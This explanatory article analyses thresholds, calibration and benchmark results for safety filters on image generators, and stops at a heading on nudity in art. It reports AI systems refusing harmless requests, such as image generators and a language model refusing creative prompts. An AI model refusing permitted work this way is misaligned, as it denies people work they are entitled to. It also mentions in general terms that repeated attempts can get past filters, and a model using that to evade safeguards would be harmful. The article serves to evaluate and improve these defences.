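Small changes in a cosine similarity threshold can have large effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes a filter that removes generated medical images if they are too similar to a training photograph. To choose the threshold, the researchers looked at pairs of real photographs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Only 0.7% of these pairs showed the same lesion. Raising the threshold to 0.93 would exclude many of the false matches, but also 45% of the true ones.

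### Why the midpoint can fail

If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the AUC determines how much Panda and AP's midpoint threshold should detect. The table compares that prediction with the results obtained for handwritten digits with the inverter and the difference of means.

| Digit | Marked images per group | AUC | Expected detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
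| 5 | 20 | 0.74 | 68% | 11% |
| 5 | 40 | 0.75 | 68% | 33% |
| 5 | 60 | 0.76 | 69% | 39% |
| 8 | 20 | 0.61 | 58% | 1% |

For digit 5, the filter ranked the images fairly well, but its threshold was far too high. Marking three times as many images more than tripled the detection rate and barely changed the AUC, so most of the gain must have come from a better threshold. The filter also seems to have blocked few images of any kind, since its FID was 0.65, compared with 2.34 for the version that used the GAN's own vectors.

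A few extreme scores may have caused this, because they can shift an average a long way. Suppose nine unwanted images score 1 and a tenth scores 31, so their average is 4. If harmless images average 0, the midpoint is 2, and the filter misses nine of the ten unwanted images. A few unusually long vectors from the inverter could skew projection similarity in this way. The published results don't include the individual scores needed to confirm it.

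Even without extreme scores, the midpoint ignores how widely each group varies. Suppose harmless items score 0 on average and unwanted ones score 2, so the midpoint is 1:

| Standard deviation, harmless | Standard deviation, unwanted | Harmless refused at midpoint | Unwanted missed at midpoint | Threshold that refuses 5% of harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2% | 25% | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 2% | 2.47 |

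The midpoint also ignores how rare unwanted items are. If both groups have the same standard deviation σ, the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes is

T = midpoint + (σ² / D) ln[(1 − p) / p]

where D is the distance between the two averages and p is the share of unwanted items. The extra term is zero only if p is one half. With σ = 1, D = 2 and p = 1%, the threshold rises from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × ln 99 = 3.3. The filter then refuses only 0.05% of harmless items, but it misses 90% of unwanted ones.

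### The most accurate value

That example also shows why maximising accuracy is risky when unwanted requests are rare. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning Latent Guard's threshold on CoPro's validation data, which has as many unwanted prompts as harmless ones. But tuning on such data gives equal weight to the detection rate and the false refusal rate, and few operators would choose that weighting if nearly all their users' requests were harmless.

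Using a single threshold for all six CoPro tests seems to have lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points on explicit prompts with trained concepts. Judging by the AUC, the best threshold for that test would reach about 94% accuracy if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. On the other five tests, accuracy was within two points of the same kind of estimate, so the threshold seems to suit the harder prompts.

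Liu and colleagues retuned the threshold for each outside dataset, both for their own method and for the rival methods. This makes the comparison fair, but it requires labelled examples of the prompts that the filter will face. An operator who kept the CoPro threshold would probably get lower accuracy than the published figures.

### Fixing the rate of false refusals

An operator can instead set a limit on the share of harmless requests it refuses, then detect as many harmful ones as possible within that limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which concerns monitors for language-model agents, recommends this over comparing AUCs, because the AUC covers many thresholds that no operator would use.

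The limit applies only to harmless requests, so an operator can set it without knowing how common unwanted ones are. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer the limit to measures such as precision, the share of flagged items that are unwanted. Precision depends on how common misuse is, and benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does.

A filter can stay within a limit on the overall share of harmless requests it refuses and still refuse one group's far more often. If it refuses 43% of harmless requests from nurses and 3% of those from everyone else, and nurses send one in twenty harmless requests, the overall rate is 5%.

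Tied scores can also make a low limit impossible to meet. If 2% of harmless items share the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 2% of harmless items. Cosine similarities rarely tie, but scores from language models often do. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how likely emails were to be phishing, and it used only 11 different values. A threshold tuned to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4.0% of them in the test.

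To compare detectors, Li and colleagues set the 5% threshold using the same 300 harmless prompts on which they measured false refusals. This treats all the detectors equally, but an operator has to choose a threshold before the requests arrive.

### Ranking a request against harmless ones

CSTI therefore has its own rule for use in practice. Li and colleagues set aside 200 harmless prompts that they had not used to fit the detector and scored them all. They chose a level of α = 0.075, so CSTI stops a new request if

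(1 + k) / 201 ≤ 0.075

CSTI stops a request if at most 14 of the 200 harmless prompts score as high. The left side is 15/201, or 0.0746, when k = 14, but rises to 16/201, or 0.0796, when k = 15, and the request continues.

This is a form of conformal calibration, a statistical method that limits an error rate without assuming a particular shape for the score distribution. If the new request is harmless and all orderings of its score and the other 200 are equally likely, its score has a 15/201 chance of being among the top 15. The chance of a false refusal is therefore at most about 7.5%.

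Exchangeability means that every ordering is equally likely. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), it holds if the calibration examples and the new item come independently from the same distribution, and if the developers fixed the scoring method before they saw the calibration examples. The rule guarantees nothing about detection, since a detector that gave every request a random score would also meet the 7.5% limit.

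The guarantee is also only an average over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the false refusal rate for a single set. For CSTI it is Beta(15, 186), with a mean of 7.5% and a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, so a true rate anywhere from 4% to 11% would be unsurprising. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that an unlucky calibration set affects all later requests in the same direction, so the error doesn't average out as the filter handles more traffic.

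Low limits need many more harmless examples. The smallest value of (1 + k) / (n + 1) is 1 / (n + 1), so a limit of 0.1%, the rate used in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, needs at least 999 harmless examples before the filter can stop anything. Even with 1,600 examples, Bates and colleagues find that a filter with a 1% limit could quite possibly refuse more than 1.5% of harmless cases. They also describe stricter rules that keep to the limit for, say, 90% of calibration sets, but these rules detect less.

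### CSTI's false refusals in practice

With this rule, CSTI refused 4.2% of harmless test prompts on average when it combined its three readings. Versions that used only step 5, 10 or 15 refused 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4%, all above the 7.5% level. The rank rule should keep false refusals near 7.5% however good the score is, so a better score should increase detection rather than reduce false refusals. Li and colleagues nevertheless take these results as evidence that combining the readings reduces false refusals.

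Chance could explain some of these differences, but probably not all. For one detector, the standard error is about 1.9 points from calibrating on 200 prompts and 1.5 points from measuring the result on 300 prompts, or about 2.4 points combined. The rates for steps 5 and 10 are 3.5 and 2.5 standard errors above 7.5%. These rates are averages over several detectors, so they should vary less than one detector's rate. The other two rates are within 1.5 standard errors of 7.5%, so either could be due to chance if the detectors' errors tend to go in the same direction.

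More likely, the calibration and test prompts were not exchangeable, perhaps because they came from different sources. Bista and colleagues note that if the distributions of harmless items differ, the limit rises from α to α + ε, where ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A false refusal rate of 15.9% would require an ε of about 8 percentage points. In Bista and colleagues' experiments, a classifier calibrated to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails flagged 2.1% when the test emails came from a different collection. If CSTI's prompts had this problem, its 4.2% may not hold for an operator's real traffic either.

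Calibrating on real traffic makes the examples more representative, but they may include some unwanted requests. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that such contamination usually makes the rule too lenient. Suppose 5 of CSTI's 200 calibration prompts were actually unwanted and had the highest scores. To be refused, a new request would then have to rank among the top 10 harmless prompts instead of the top 15. The false refusal rate would fall to about 5%, and more unwanted requests would get through.

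An operator can also reverse the rule and calibrate on unwanted examples, which limits misses. With 200 such examples and a 5% limit, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* describes this version for filters that reject unsafe robot actions. However, this version doesn't limit false refusals, and exchangeability is harder to defend because people trying to evade a filter adapt their requests to it.

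A related robotics method, *AnySafe* (2025), calibrates a similarity threshold to a user's idea of what counts as too similar. An operator could likewise set the threshold here by labelling borderline pictures instead of choosing a cosine value directly.

### How many flagged requests are really unwanted?

As the first section showed, most refusals can be mistakes when unwanted requests are rare. If p is the share of unwanted requests, d the detection rate and f the false refusal rate, then

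precision = p d / [p d + (1 − p) f]

Suppose 1% of requests are unwanted, and a filter refuses 95% of them and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it refuses 95 of the 100 unwanted ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 refused requests, or 16%, are unwanted.

For half of the flagged requests to be unwanted, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.96% with the detection rate unchanged. At rates this low, small reductions noticeably improve precision, the share of flagged items that are unwanted. In a test by Bista and colleagues in which 2% of emails were phishing or spam, conformal calibration reduced the number of legitimate emails flagged from 83 to 58 per 10,000. Precision rose from 71% to 78%, with almost no loss of detection.

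### Many concepts, one limit

A filter that refuses any item matching a concept on its list refuses more harmless items as the list grows. With 17 independent concepts and a false refusal rate of 0.5% for each, it refuses 1 − 0.995¹⁷, or 8.2%, of harmless items. With 578 concepts, the length of Latent Guard's training list, it would refuse 94% at the same rate per concept.

Real concepts overlap, so the total false alarm rate is usually lower than it would be if they were independent. The 17 concepts in Stable Diffusion's checker all concern nudity or sex, and a harmless picture that matches one is more likely to match another. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, reports that seven detectors with a false alarm rate of 10% each led to a review rate of 47%, compared with the 52% expected from independent detectors.

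The benchmark solves this with a limit on the combined score instead of one on each detector. An image filter can do the same. For each harmless example, the operator subtracts each concept's threshold from that concept's score and keeps the largest result. The rank rule then gives a single correction for all the thresholds. In Stable Diffusion's checker, the starting value of the adjustment could apply this correction, because it shifts all 17 thresholds equally.

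### Who pays for each mistake?

All these rules depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false refusal, even when this is unstated. Kramár and colleagues make the comparison explicit for their Gemini probes. They choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted average of error rates on their validation data. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity requests.

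The low weight on missed attacks partly reflects how rare they are. If one request in a thousand is an attack, weights of 5 and 50 treat a single missed attack as roughly as bad as 100 refusals of ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues had first given missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it because the probes missed too many. For the kind of probe they selected, the change reduced the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, but increased false alarms on short cybersecurity questions from 2.0% to 6.7%. (The weights also determined which training run they kept, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.)

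Costs can also go into the earlier formula for bell curves of equal width. If c_r is the cost of refusing a harmless item and c_m the cost of a miss, the best threshold is

T = midpoint + (σ² / D) ln[(1 − p) c_r / (p c_m)]

With the same numbers as before (σ = 1, D = 2 and 1% unwanted), this gives:

| A miss is as bad as | Threshold | Unwanted missed | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false refusal | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
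| 10 false refusals | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 100 false refusals | 0.99 | 16% | 16% |
| 1,000 false refusals | −0.16 | 1.6% | 56% |

This is why some concepts deserve lower thresholds than others. A sexual image of a child is far worse than a picture of someone smoking, and Stable Diffusion's developers lowered their thresholds for pictures that seem to show children. But as the last row shows, a mediocre detector set to catch nearly everything also blocks more than half of harmless requests. For the most serious content, an operator therefore needs a better detector as well as a lower threshold.

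The two errors also affect different people. A false refusal affects the user, who can often rephrase the request, and perhaps the operator, who may lose a customer. A miss can harm someone who never used the service, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake nude picture. Because she isn't a customer, an operator who looks only at customer complaints and lost sales will tend to set the threshold too high. On a service for adults that blocks mild nudity, however, mistakes may mainly harm the artists and doctors whose requests it refuses.

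A filter can respond to some flagged items with something milder than a refusal. Bista and colleagues use the rank score to sort emails into four groups. Emails that score above about 90% of legitimate ones go to an analyst, those above about 99% go to a specialist, and only those above about 99.5% can be blocked automatically. An image service could add a warning or run a slower check on borderline requests. False alarms would then do less harm, so the operator could flag more requests.

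### When to set the threshold again

A threshold is meaningful only for the kind of scores used to choose it. A cosine similarity of 0.19 may indicate a match with one encoder but not with another, and Li and colleagues had to calibrate CSTI separately for each generator and concept.

Bista and colleagues recommend that after any change to the scoring system, the operator should freeze the new version, collect and score fresh harmless examples, and recalculate the threshold before using that version. The operator should do the same after adding a concept to a list.

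An output check needs to be tested again when the generator changes, even if the check's encoder stays the same. A new generator may draw skin, clothing or cartoons differently, which can shift the scores of harmless pictures. For instance, developers who add Stable Diffusion's checker to SDXL are using thresholds chosen in 2022, before SDXL existed.

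## How much unwanted content gets through?

Several groups have tested Stable Diffusion's checker, with its 2022 thresholds, on hand-labelled images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared the checker with seven other classifiers on 10,146 images, some from the web and some AI-generated.

### How UnsafeBench labels its images

Qu and colleagues drew 158 keywords from OpenAI's 2022 content policy for its image generator, which lists 11 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. They used the keywords to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated ones. Two of the researchers labelled each image as safe, unsafe or unclear, and a third settled disagreements. Dropping the unclear images left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones. The safe images also came from searches for unsafe keywords, so they are probably harder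 to classify than ordinary pictures.

Some of the 11 categories reflect one company's rules more than they reflect harm. The political category covers ballot boxes and protests, and the health category covers vaccination. Letting through a picture of a vaccination clinic therefore counts as an error, though many operators would want to allow it.

The annotators often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.47:

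kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Judging by how common the three labels were, two annotators would agree by chance on about 37% of images, so a kappa of 0.47 means they actually agreed on about 66%. Some disagreements were over images that the researchers later dropped as unclear, so agreement on the rest was probably higher. Even so, a filter that copied one annotator perfectly would be marked wrong whenever the other two outvoted that annotator. No classifier can be expected to score close to 1 on these labels, and small differences between classifiers mean little.

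### The checker's score on sexual content

Qu and colleagues scored Stable Diffusion's checker only on the sexual category because it does not cover the other ten. They used F1, which combines the detection rate with precision. The last row is calculated from the numbers of safe and unsafe images.

| Classifier | All sexual-category images | Real | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.827 |
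| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.777 | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| Unsafe Diffusion's classifier | 0.757 | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| NSFW Detector | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Flagging every image | 0.786 | 0.817 | 0.757 |

GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP are general models that can read images, while the others are smaller, specialised classifiers. The checker, which uses 17 word-based vectors and hand-set thresholds, comes second overall. But a filter that flagged every image would get the same F1 score, because 683 of the 1,054 images in this category are unsafe. F1 doesn't count the safe images a filter correctly passes, so when most images are unsafe, flagging everything can score as well as filtering carefully.

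F1 does at least limit how many unsafe images the checker can have missed. With precision P and detection rate R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For a given F1 score, recall (R) is lowest when precision (P) is 1, which gives R = F1 / (2 − F1). The checker therefore missed at most 29% of the real sexual images and at most 43% of the AI-generated ones. It must have missed at least 6% of the AI-generated ones, because there were only 213 safe images it could flag by mistake.

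In the other categories, a higher F1 doesn't always mean fewer misses. The classifier Q16 compares a picture's CLIP embedding with two learned vectors, one for acceptable content and one for unacceptable content. On hateful images, Q16 had an F1 of 0.533 and GPT-4V had 0.423, but Q16 missed 31% of those images while GPT-4V missed only 14%. GPT-4V's F1 was lower because it flagged 43% of the safe images, compared with 17% for Q16.

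### Real and AI-generated pictures

The checker's F1 was 0.106 lower on AI-generated images than on real ones. Part of this drop comes from the different mix of images in the two sets, since flagging every image also scores 0.06 lower on the AI-generated set. The rest suggests that the checker is worse at recognising nudity in AI-generated images, the only kind it has to judge in practice.

Qu and colleagues examined the errors of Stable Diffusion's checker, NSFW Detector and NudeNet together. Many of the AI-generated images that these classifiers missed were in an artistic style, and others were grids of four or nine small pictures. To test whether these features caused the misses, the researchers took real images that NSFW Detector and NudeNet had recognised as sexual, or that Q16 had recognised as violent, and made versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings or had increasing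 numbers of grid cells. Accuracy generally fell as either change increased. This supports the explanation, but the test used only 17 original images and did not include Stable Diffusion's checker, so it doesn't show how much of the checker's drop these features account for.

Some classifiers do better on real images and others on AI-generated ones. Unsafe Diffusion's classifier, trained only on AI-generated images, did better on those than on real ones.

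### What 59% agreement means

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, reports less favorable results. Two annotators labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and resolved disagreements through discussion. Their agreement before discussion, measured by kappa, was 0.786, much higher than in UnsafeBench. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the final labels on 59.0% of the images, Unsafe Diffusion's classifier on 73.5%, and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%.

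The 59% accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Suppose half of the 400 images were unsafe. A filter that caught 20% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones would be right 59% of the time, as would one that caught 98% and wrongly flagged 80%. The first case is far more likely here, because the researchers' prompts also covered violence, hate, disturbing content and politics, which the checker isn't designed to detect. The figure is a good reason not to rely on the checker as a general safety filter, but it is weak evidence of how well the checker detects nudity.

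Another study separates the two questions. *Beyond the Safety Tax* reports how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe pictures from the I2P prompts, with and without the checker:

| Content | No filter | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23% | 8% |
| Shocking | 37% | 31% |
| Violence | 32% | 28% |
| Self-harm | 27% | 24% |
| Hate | 23% | 18% |
| Harassment | 20% | 15% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 22% |
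| All | 27% | 21% |

The checker removed about two thirds of the unsafe sexual pictures and an eighth of the violent ones. In a separate test on two sets of nudity prompts, it removed 73% of the nudity from one and 54% from the other. So probably a quarter to a half of sexual content gets past the checker, along with nearly all other unsafe content. However, these tests used automatic labels. The labels for the I2P results came from Q16 and NudeNet, and Qu and colleagues found that this pair reached an F1 of only 0.665 on human-labelled images.

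### Filters against 14 kinds of risk

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested prompt and output filters on the same 6,432 prompts, which cover 14 categories, including copyrighted characters and political figures. They generated two pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A prompt counted as successful if at least one picture passed the filter and their own detector, which was 91.8% accurate, found the risk in it. This is a stricter test of the filters than counting pictures. If each picture independently had a 50% chance of being risky and passing the filter, 75% of the prompts would succeed.

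The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded. Its first column averages all 14 categories.

| Filter | All | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Cartoon characters | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 98% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| NSFW Detector (image) | 66% | 17% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Q16 (image) | 51% | 83% | 37% | 79% | 76% |
| Text classifier | 25% | 1% | 11% | 59% | 31% |
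| Keyword list | 12% | 2% | 22% | 3% | 18% |
| All four | 9% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 18% |

Of the two image filters, NSFW Detector, a small classifier on CLIP embeddings, stops most pornography but hardly any weapons, while Q16 stops more than half of the weapons prompts but little pornography.

The researchers conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in prompts than in images, but their test favours prompt filters. They had rewritten the prompts to state the risky content clearly, and they wrote the keyword list for this benchmark after finding that existing lists missed too much. They also give no false refusal rates for the filters. A list that blocks every prompt that mentions a weapon would score well on this test, but it would also block a museum's request for a picture of a medieval sword.

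### Latent Guard at 5% false refusals

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by setting each detector's threshold so that it refuses 5% of harmless prompts. They tested their own method, CSTI, and six existing detectors on the same five generators and eight prompt collections.

| Detector | What it reads | Average detection rate | Range across generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Prompt | 25% | 25% |
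| GuardT2I | Prompt embedding, translated back into words | 41% | 40–42% |
| Latent Guard | Prompt embedding, compared with listed concepts | 41% | 40–43% |
| DAG | Attention maps during generation | 52% | 43–60% |
| Wukong | Features during generation | 81% | 76–87% |
| IGD | Predicted noise | 84% | 76–91% |
| CSTI | Activations with and without the prompt | 95% | 92–96% |

Latent Guard missed more than half of the unwanted prompts, although its developers had reported AUCs as high as 0.985. The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. If the scores of harmless and unwanted prompts follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines the detection rate at 5% false refusals:

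detection rate = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Applied to Latent Guard's original tests, the formula gives:

| Original test | AUC | Expected detection at 5% | Li and colleagues' nearest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPro, explicit prompts | 0.985 | 92% | None |
| CoPro, disguised prompts | 0.908 | 59% | 52–66% on disguised prompts |
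| I2P++ | 0.749 | 24% | 19–25% on I2P |

The new results are almost exactly what we would expect from the old ones. The best AUC came from explicit prompts written by the same language model that wrote the training data. Li and colleagues instead used disguised prompts and prompts from real users, on which Latent Guard had always been weaker. The limit on false refusals also matters, because under that limit even a filter with an AUC of 0.908 would miss about four in ten unwanted prompts.

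Li and colleagues developed CSTI and ran the comparison themselves, which is a reason for caution about its lead. They fitted separate CSTI detectors for nudity and violence on each generator, while Latent Guard is a general filter with a long list of concepts. Latent Guard might do better on nudity if its layer were trained specifically on that subject. But its results in this comparison match those its own developers reported, so Li and colleagues are unlikely to have handicapped it much.

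Latent Guard's low detection rate on I2P also overstates how much unwanted content gets through. Many I2P prompts lead to harmless pictures, so some of the prompts it missed would have produced nothing an operator wanted to block.

### Why unwanted content gets past

Much of the missed content belongs to concepts that nobody listed. The clearest cases are violence with Stable Diffusion's checker and cartoon characters with NSFW Detector, where the share that got through barely changed. To catch this content, the operator has to add a reference vector or a second filter. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the existing filter isn't checking for the unlisted concept.

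Other items, such as paintings and grids of nude figures, belong to a listed concept but lie far from its reference vector. Disguised prompts cause a similar problem for text filters. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these items but cause more false refusals. Better reference vectors, or a different latent space, can bring the items closer to the concept. This is probably why detectors that use the generator's internal state do much better in Li and colleagues' comparison.

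In some cases the harm depends on context. A forged certificate looks like a genuine one, so their embeddings should be close together, and no similarity threshold can block the forgery and pass the genuine certificate. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied images of this kind, including false records, fake app screens and a child-friendly cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medicines. It tested five dedicated safety detectors, which are fine-tuned vision-language models rather than similarity filters, on 500 generated images that people had confirmed were harmful. The detectors caught between 2% and 44% of them.

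Judging what a picture is for requires reasoning that a single cosine similarity does not provide. Two results from that study show how much context matters. Llama Guard 4, one of the five, caught 15% of the images from the picture alone and 43% when it also received the prompt. GPT-5.4, a general model, caught 63% when Zhu and colleagues asked it to apply a general safety policy, and 91% when they had it check separately for relevant content, real harm and visual support for that harm, with an exception for harmless contexts. Under both sets of instructions, it flagged none of 200 harmless images of the same types, though with a sample that small the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as about 1.5%.

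Finally, people who download an open model can remove the filter, and a better reference vector doesn't help once they have. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* gives a rough idea of how much difference a controlled service makes. On a set of explicitly unsafe prompts, a classifier flagged 49% of the pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, which anyone can download, and 4% of those from DALL·E 2, which OpenAI runs behind its own filters. But the models differ in other ways too, and on I2P both rates were about 6%.

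### One layer among several

As *Beyond the Safety Tax* and others point out, users can evade filters, and filters leave the generator as capable of producing unwanted content as before. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, the old checker let through about as much sexual content from I2P (8%) as methods that steer or retrain the generator (between 5% and 10%). On I2P, it looked much worse only when the test included subjects it was never meant to detect. The case against filters is stronger on the two nudity collections, where the checker removed 67% of the nudity overall and the best alternatives removed 93% or 94%.

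Combining filters helps less when they miss the same items, which weakens the usual reply that a filter is only one layer of protection. If two filters each miss 20% of unwanted items and their errors are independent, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. But independence is a strong assumption. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, about 2% of the prompts would have succeeded against all four filters if errors had been independent within each category. The actual figure was 9%, so the filters tended to miss the same items. The keyword list alone let through 12%, and the other three filters together stopped only a quarter of those. For weapons and conflict, the combination let through 18% and the text classifier alone 11%, which is odd because the combination should block everything that any of its filters blocks.

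Combining filters helps most when they detect different kinds of content. For example, NSFW Detector recognises pornography and Q16 recognises violence. Combining two filters that use the same encoder and the same list of unwanted concepts would help much less.

Complete systems do better than these assembled filters. In the *InGuard* study, an ordinary prompt check and output check together reduced the share of test requests that produced unsafe pictures from 43–56% to 1–3% across five generators. The developers trained both checks on data from the same process that produced the test prompts, so the lower rates are probably close to the best case. They did not report the effect of each check on its own, so the result supports the combination but does not show that both checks were necessary.

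Some evidence also comes from ChatGPT Images, a commercial service. OpenAI says version 2.0 uses classifiers that can refuse a request before generation, followed by a reasoning model that monitors the pictures entering and leaving the generator. OpenAI's safety report on version 2.5 gives results for prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the better of two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. The other model let through 1.41%, and version 2.0 1.64%. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a forbidden picture, the safeguards stopped about 95% of such pictures with the better model. OpenAI notes that the test prompts do not reflect how often such requests arise in real use.

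A 1% rate is low for a single request, but a determined user can try many times. If every attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, 63 attempts would give an even chance of at least one forbidden picture. Real attempts are not independent, and the true number could be much lower or higher. An operator that only judges requests one at a time gives users unlimited tries, so it makes sense to count refusals per account and to review or suspend accounts with many refusals. Software on a user's own computer can't provide this safeguard.

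## Which harmless requests are refused?

The harmless requests that filters refuse are mostly ones that resemble unwanted requests. An operator can therefore measure a low false refusal rate on everyday prompts even though the filter regularly refuses harmless requests from surgeons, historians and painters.

### Mistakes near the boundary

The linear classifier that Park and colleagues trained caught 94.5% of unsafe terms, but it also wrongly flagged 27.0% of harmless terms from neighbouring subjects (combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery). It flagged 3.4% of general harmless terms, such as "river" and "sandwich". The neighbouring terms range from "carcass" and "bleeding" to "museum" and "nurse", so the rate is probably well above 27% for the ones closest to unsafe content.

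The training data help explain the gap. They contrasted unsafe terms only with unrelated ones, so the classifier never had to learn to distinguish surgery from violence.

If a tenth of harmless requests concerned neighbouring subjects, this classifier would refuse 5.8% of all harmless requests. It would refuse 27% of the harmless requests from a medical illustrator who asked only about those subjects. These figures come from single words and short phrases, though, and a full sentence gives a filter more context.

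### A benchmark of harmless look-alikes

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on full prompts. Its benchmark contains 4,600 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Most began as harmless but dangerous-sounding questions from WildGuardMix, a dataset for language models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned these questions into image requests in seven categories, including privacy, copyright and self-harm, and wrote new prompts for violence and discrimination.

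Gemini then removed prompts it considered harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category, and in every category more than 92% of those Gemini had passed were harmless. Finally, the researchers gave each prompt to another model, Chameleon, eight times and kept those it refused often enough. They also had Gemini write harmful counterparts.

The table shows how often five systems refused prompts from a sample of 1,800 harmless ones and from the 1,785 harmful counterparts.

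| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the safety checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the developer version of DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts and more of the harmful ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to its text filter, which uses a language model.

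Stable Diffusion's checker has the lowest false refusal rate, averaging 2.0%, because it refuses almost nothing. Even in the sexual category, it refused 7.5% of harmless prompts and 16.5% of harmful ones, and about 60% of the harmful ones led to a harmful picture that reached the user. Schramowski left the checker out of the Safe Latent Diffusion evaluation because of its false positives. That is compatible with the low average here, since most OVERT prompts have nothing to do with nudity and the checker refused only 1.3% of harmless prompts outside the sexual category.

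The other systems' refusal rates also vary widely by category. FLUX1.1 Pro, which checks finished pictures, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but 3.0% of those about organisations' public information. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 88% of the harmless prompts about individual privacy, a category that includes fictional people such as James Bond. On illegal activities, both systems refused a larger share of harmless prompts than of harmful ones (74% against 67% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT).

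The researchers selected prompts that had already caused trouble for Chameleon, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary users are refused. Some refusals reflect a different policy rather than a mistake. For example, OVERT treats educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, but a cautious company may not want to generate such material.

Newer systems still make such mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5, a language model, refused four other creative prompts because it mistook them for harmful requests about computer security. These few cases don't show how common such refusals are.

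### Seven detectors on the same prompts

In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested their own detector, CSTI, and six others on 1,600 harmless prompts from OVERT. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector wrongly flagged with two generators.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| GuardT2I | 32.5% | 26.1% |
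| Wukong | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Latent Guard | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| IGD | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| DAG | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| CSTI | 5.3% | 8.3% |

Before the test, Li and colleagues adapted all the trainable methods on 200 other OVERT prompts and used the best released settings for the other methods. Because the adapted detectors were tested on the same kind of prompts, an operator without such examples should expect more false refusals.

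A method with a low false refusal rate in this table may still miss many unwanted prompts. DAG wrongly flagged few prompts, but it caught only about half of the unwanted ones in the main comparison. CSTI had the highest detection rate in that comparison, but the OVERT test measured only false refusals, so it doesn't show whether adaptation lowered CSTI's detection rate.

CSTI's average false refusal rate covers all nine OVERT categories, whereas Li and colleagues' main tests concerned only nudity and violence. A detector for those two concepts is unlikely to flag a prompt about copyright. If all of CSTI's false refusals on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell in the sexual and violent categories, its rate in those categories would be about 24%. An operator would need the rates by category to know how often harmless requests from an artist or a war historian would be refused.

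### Nudity in art

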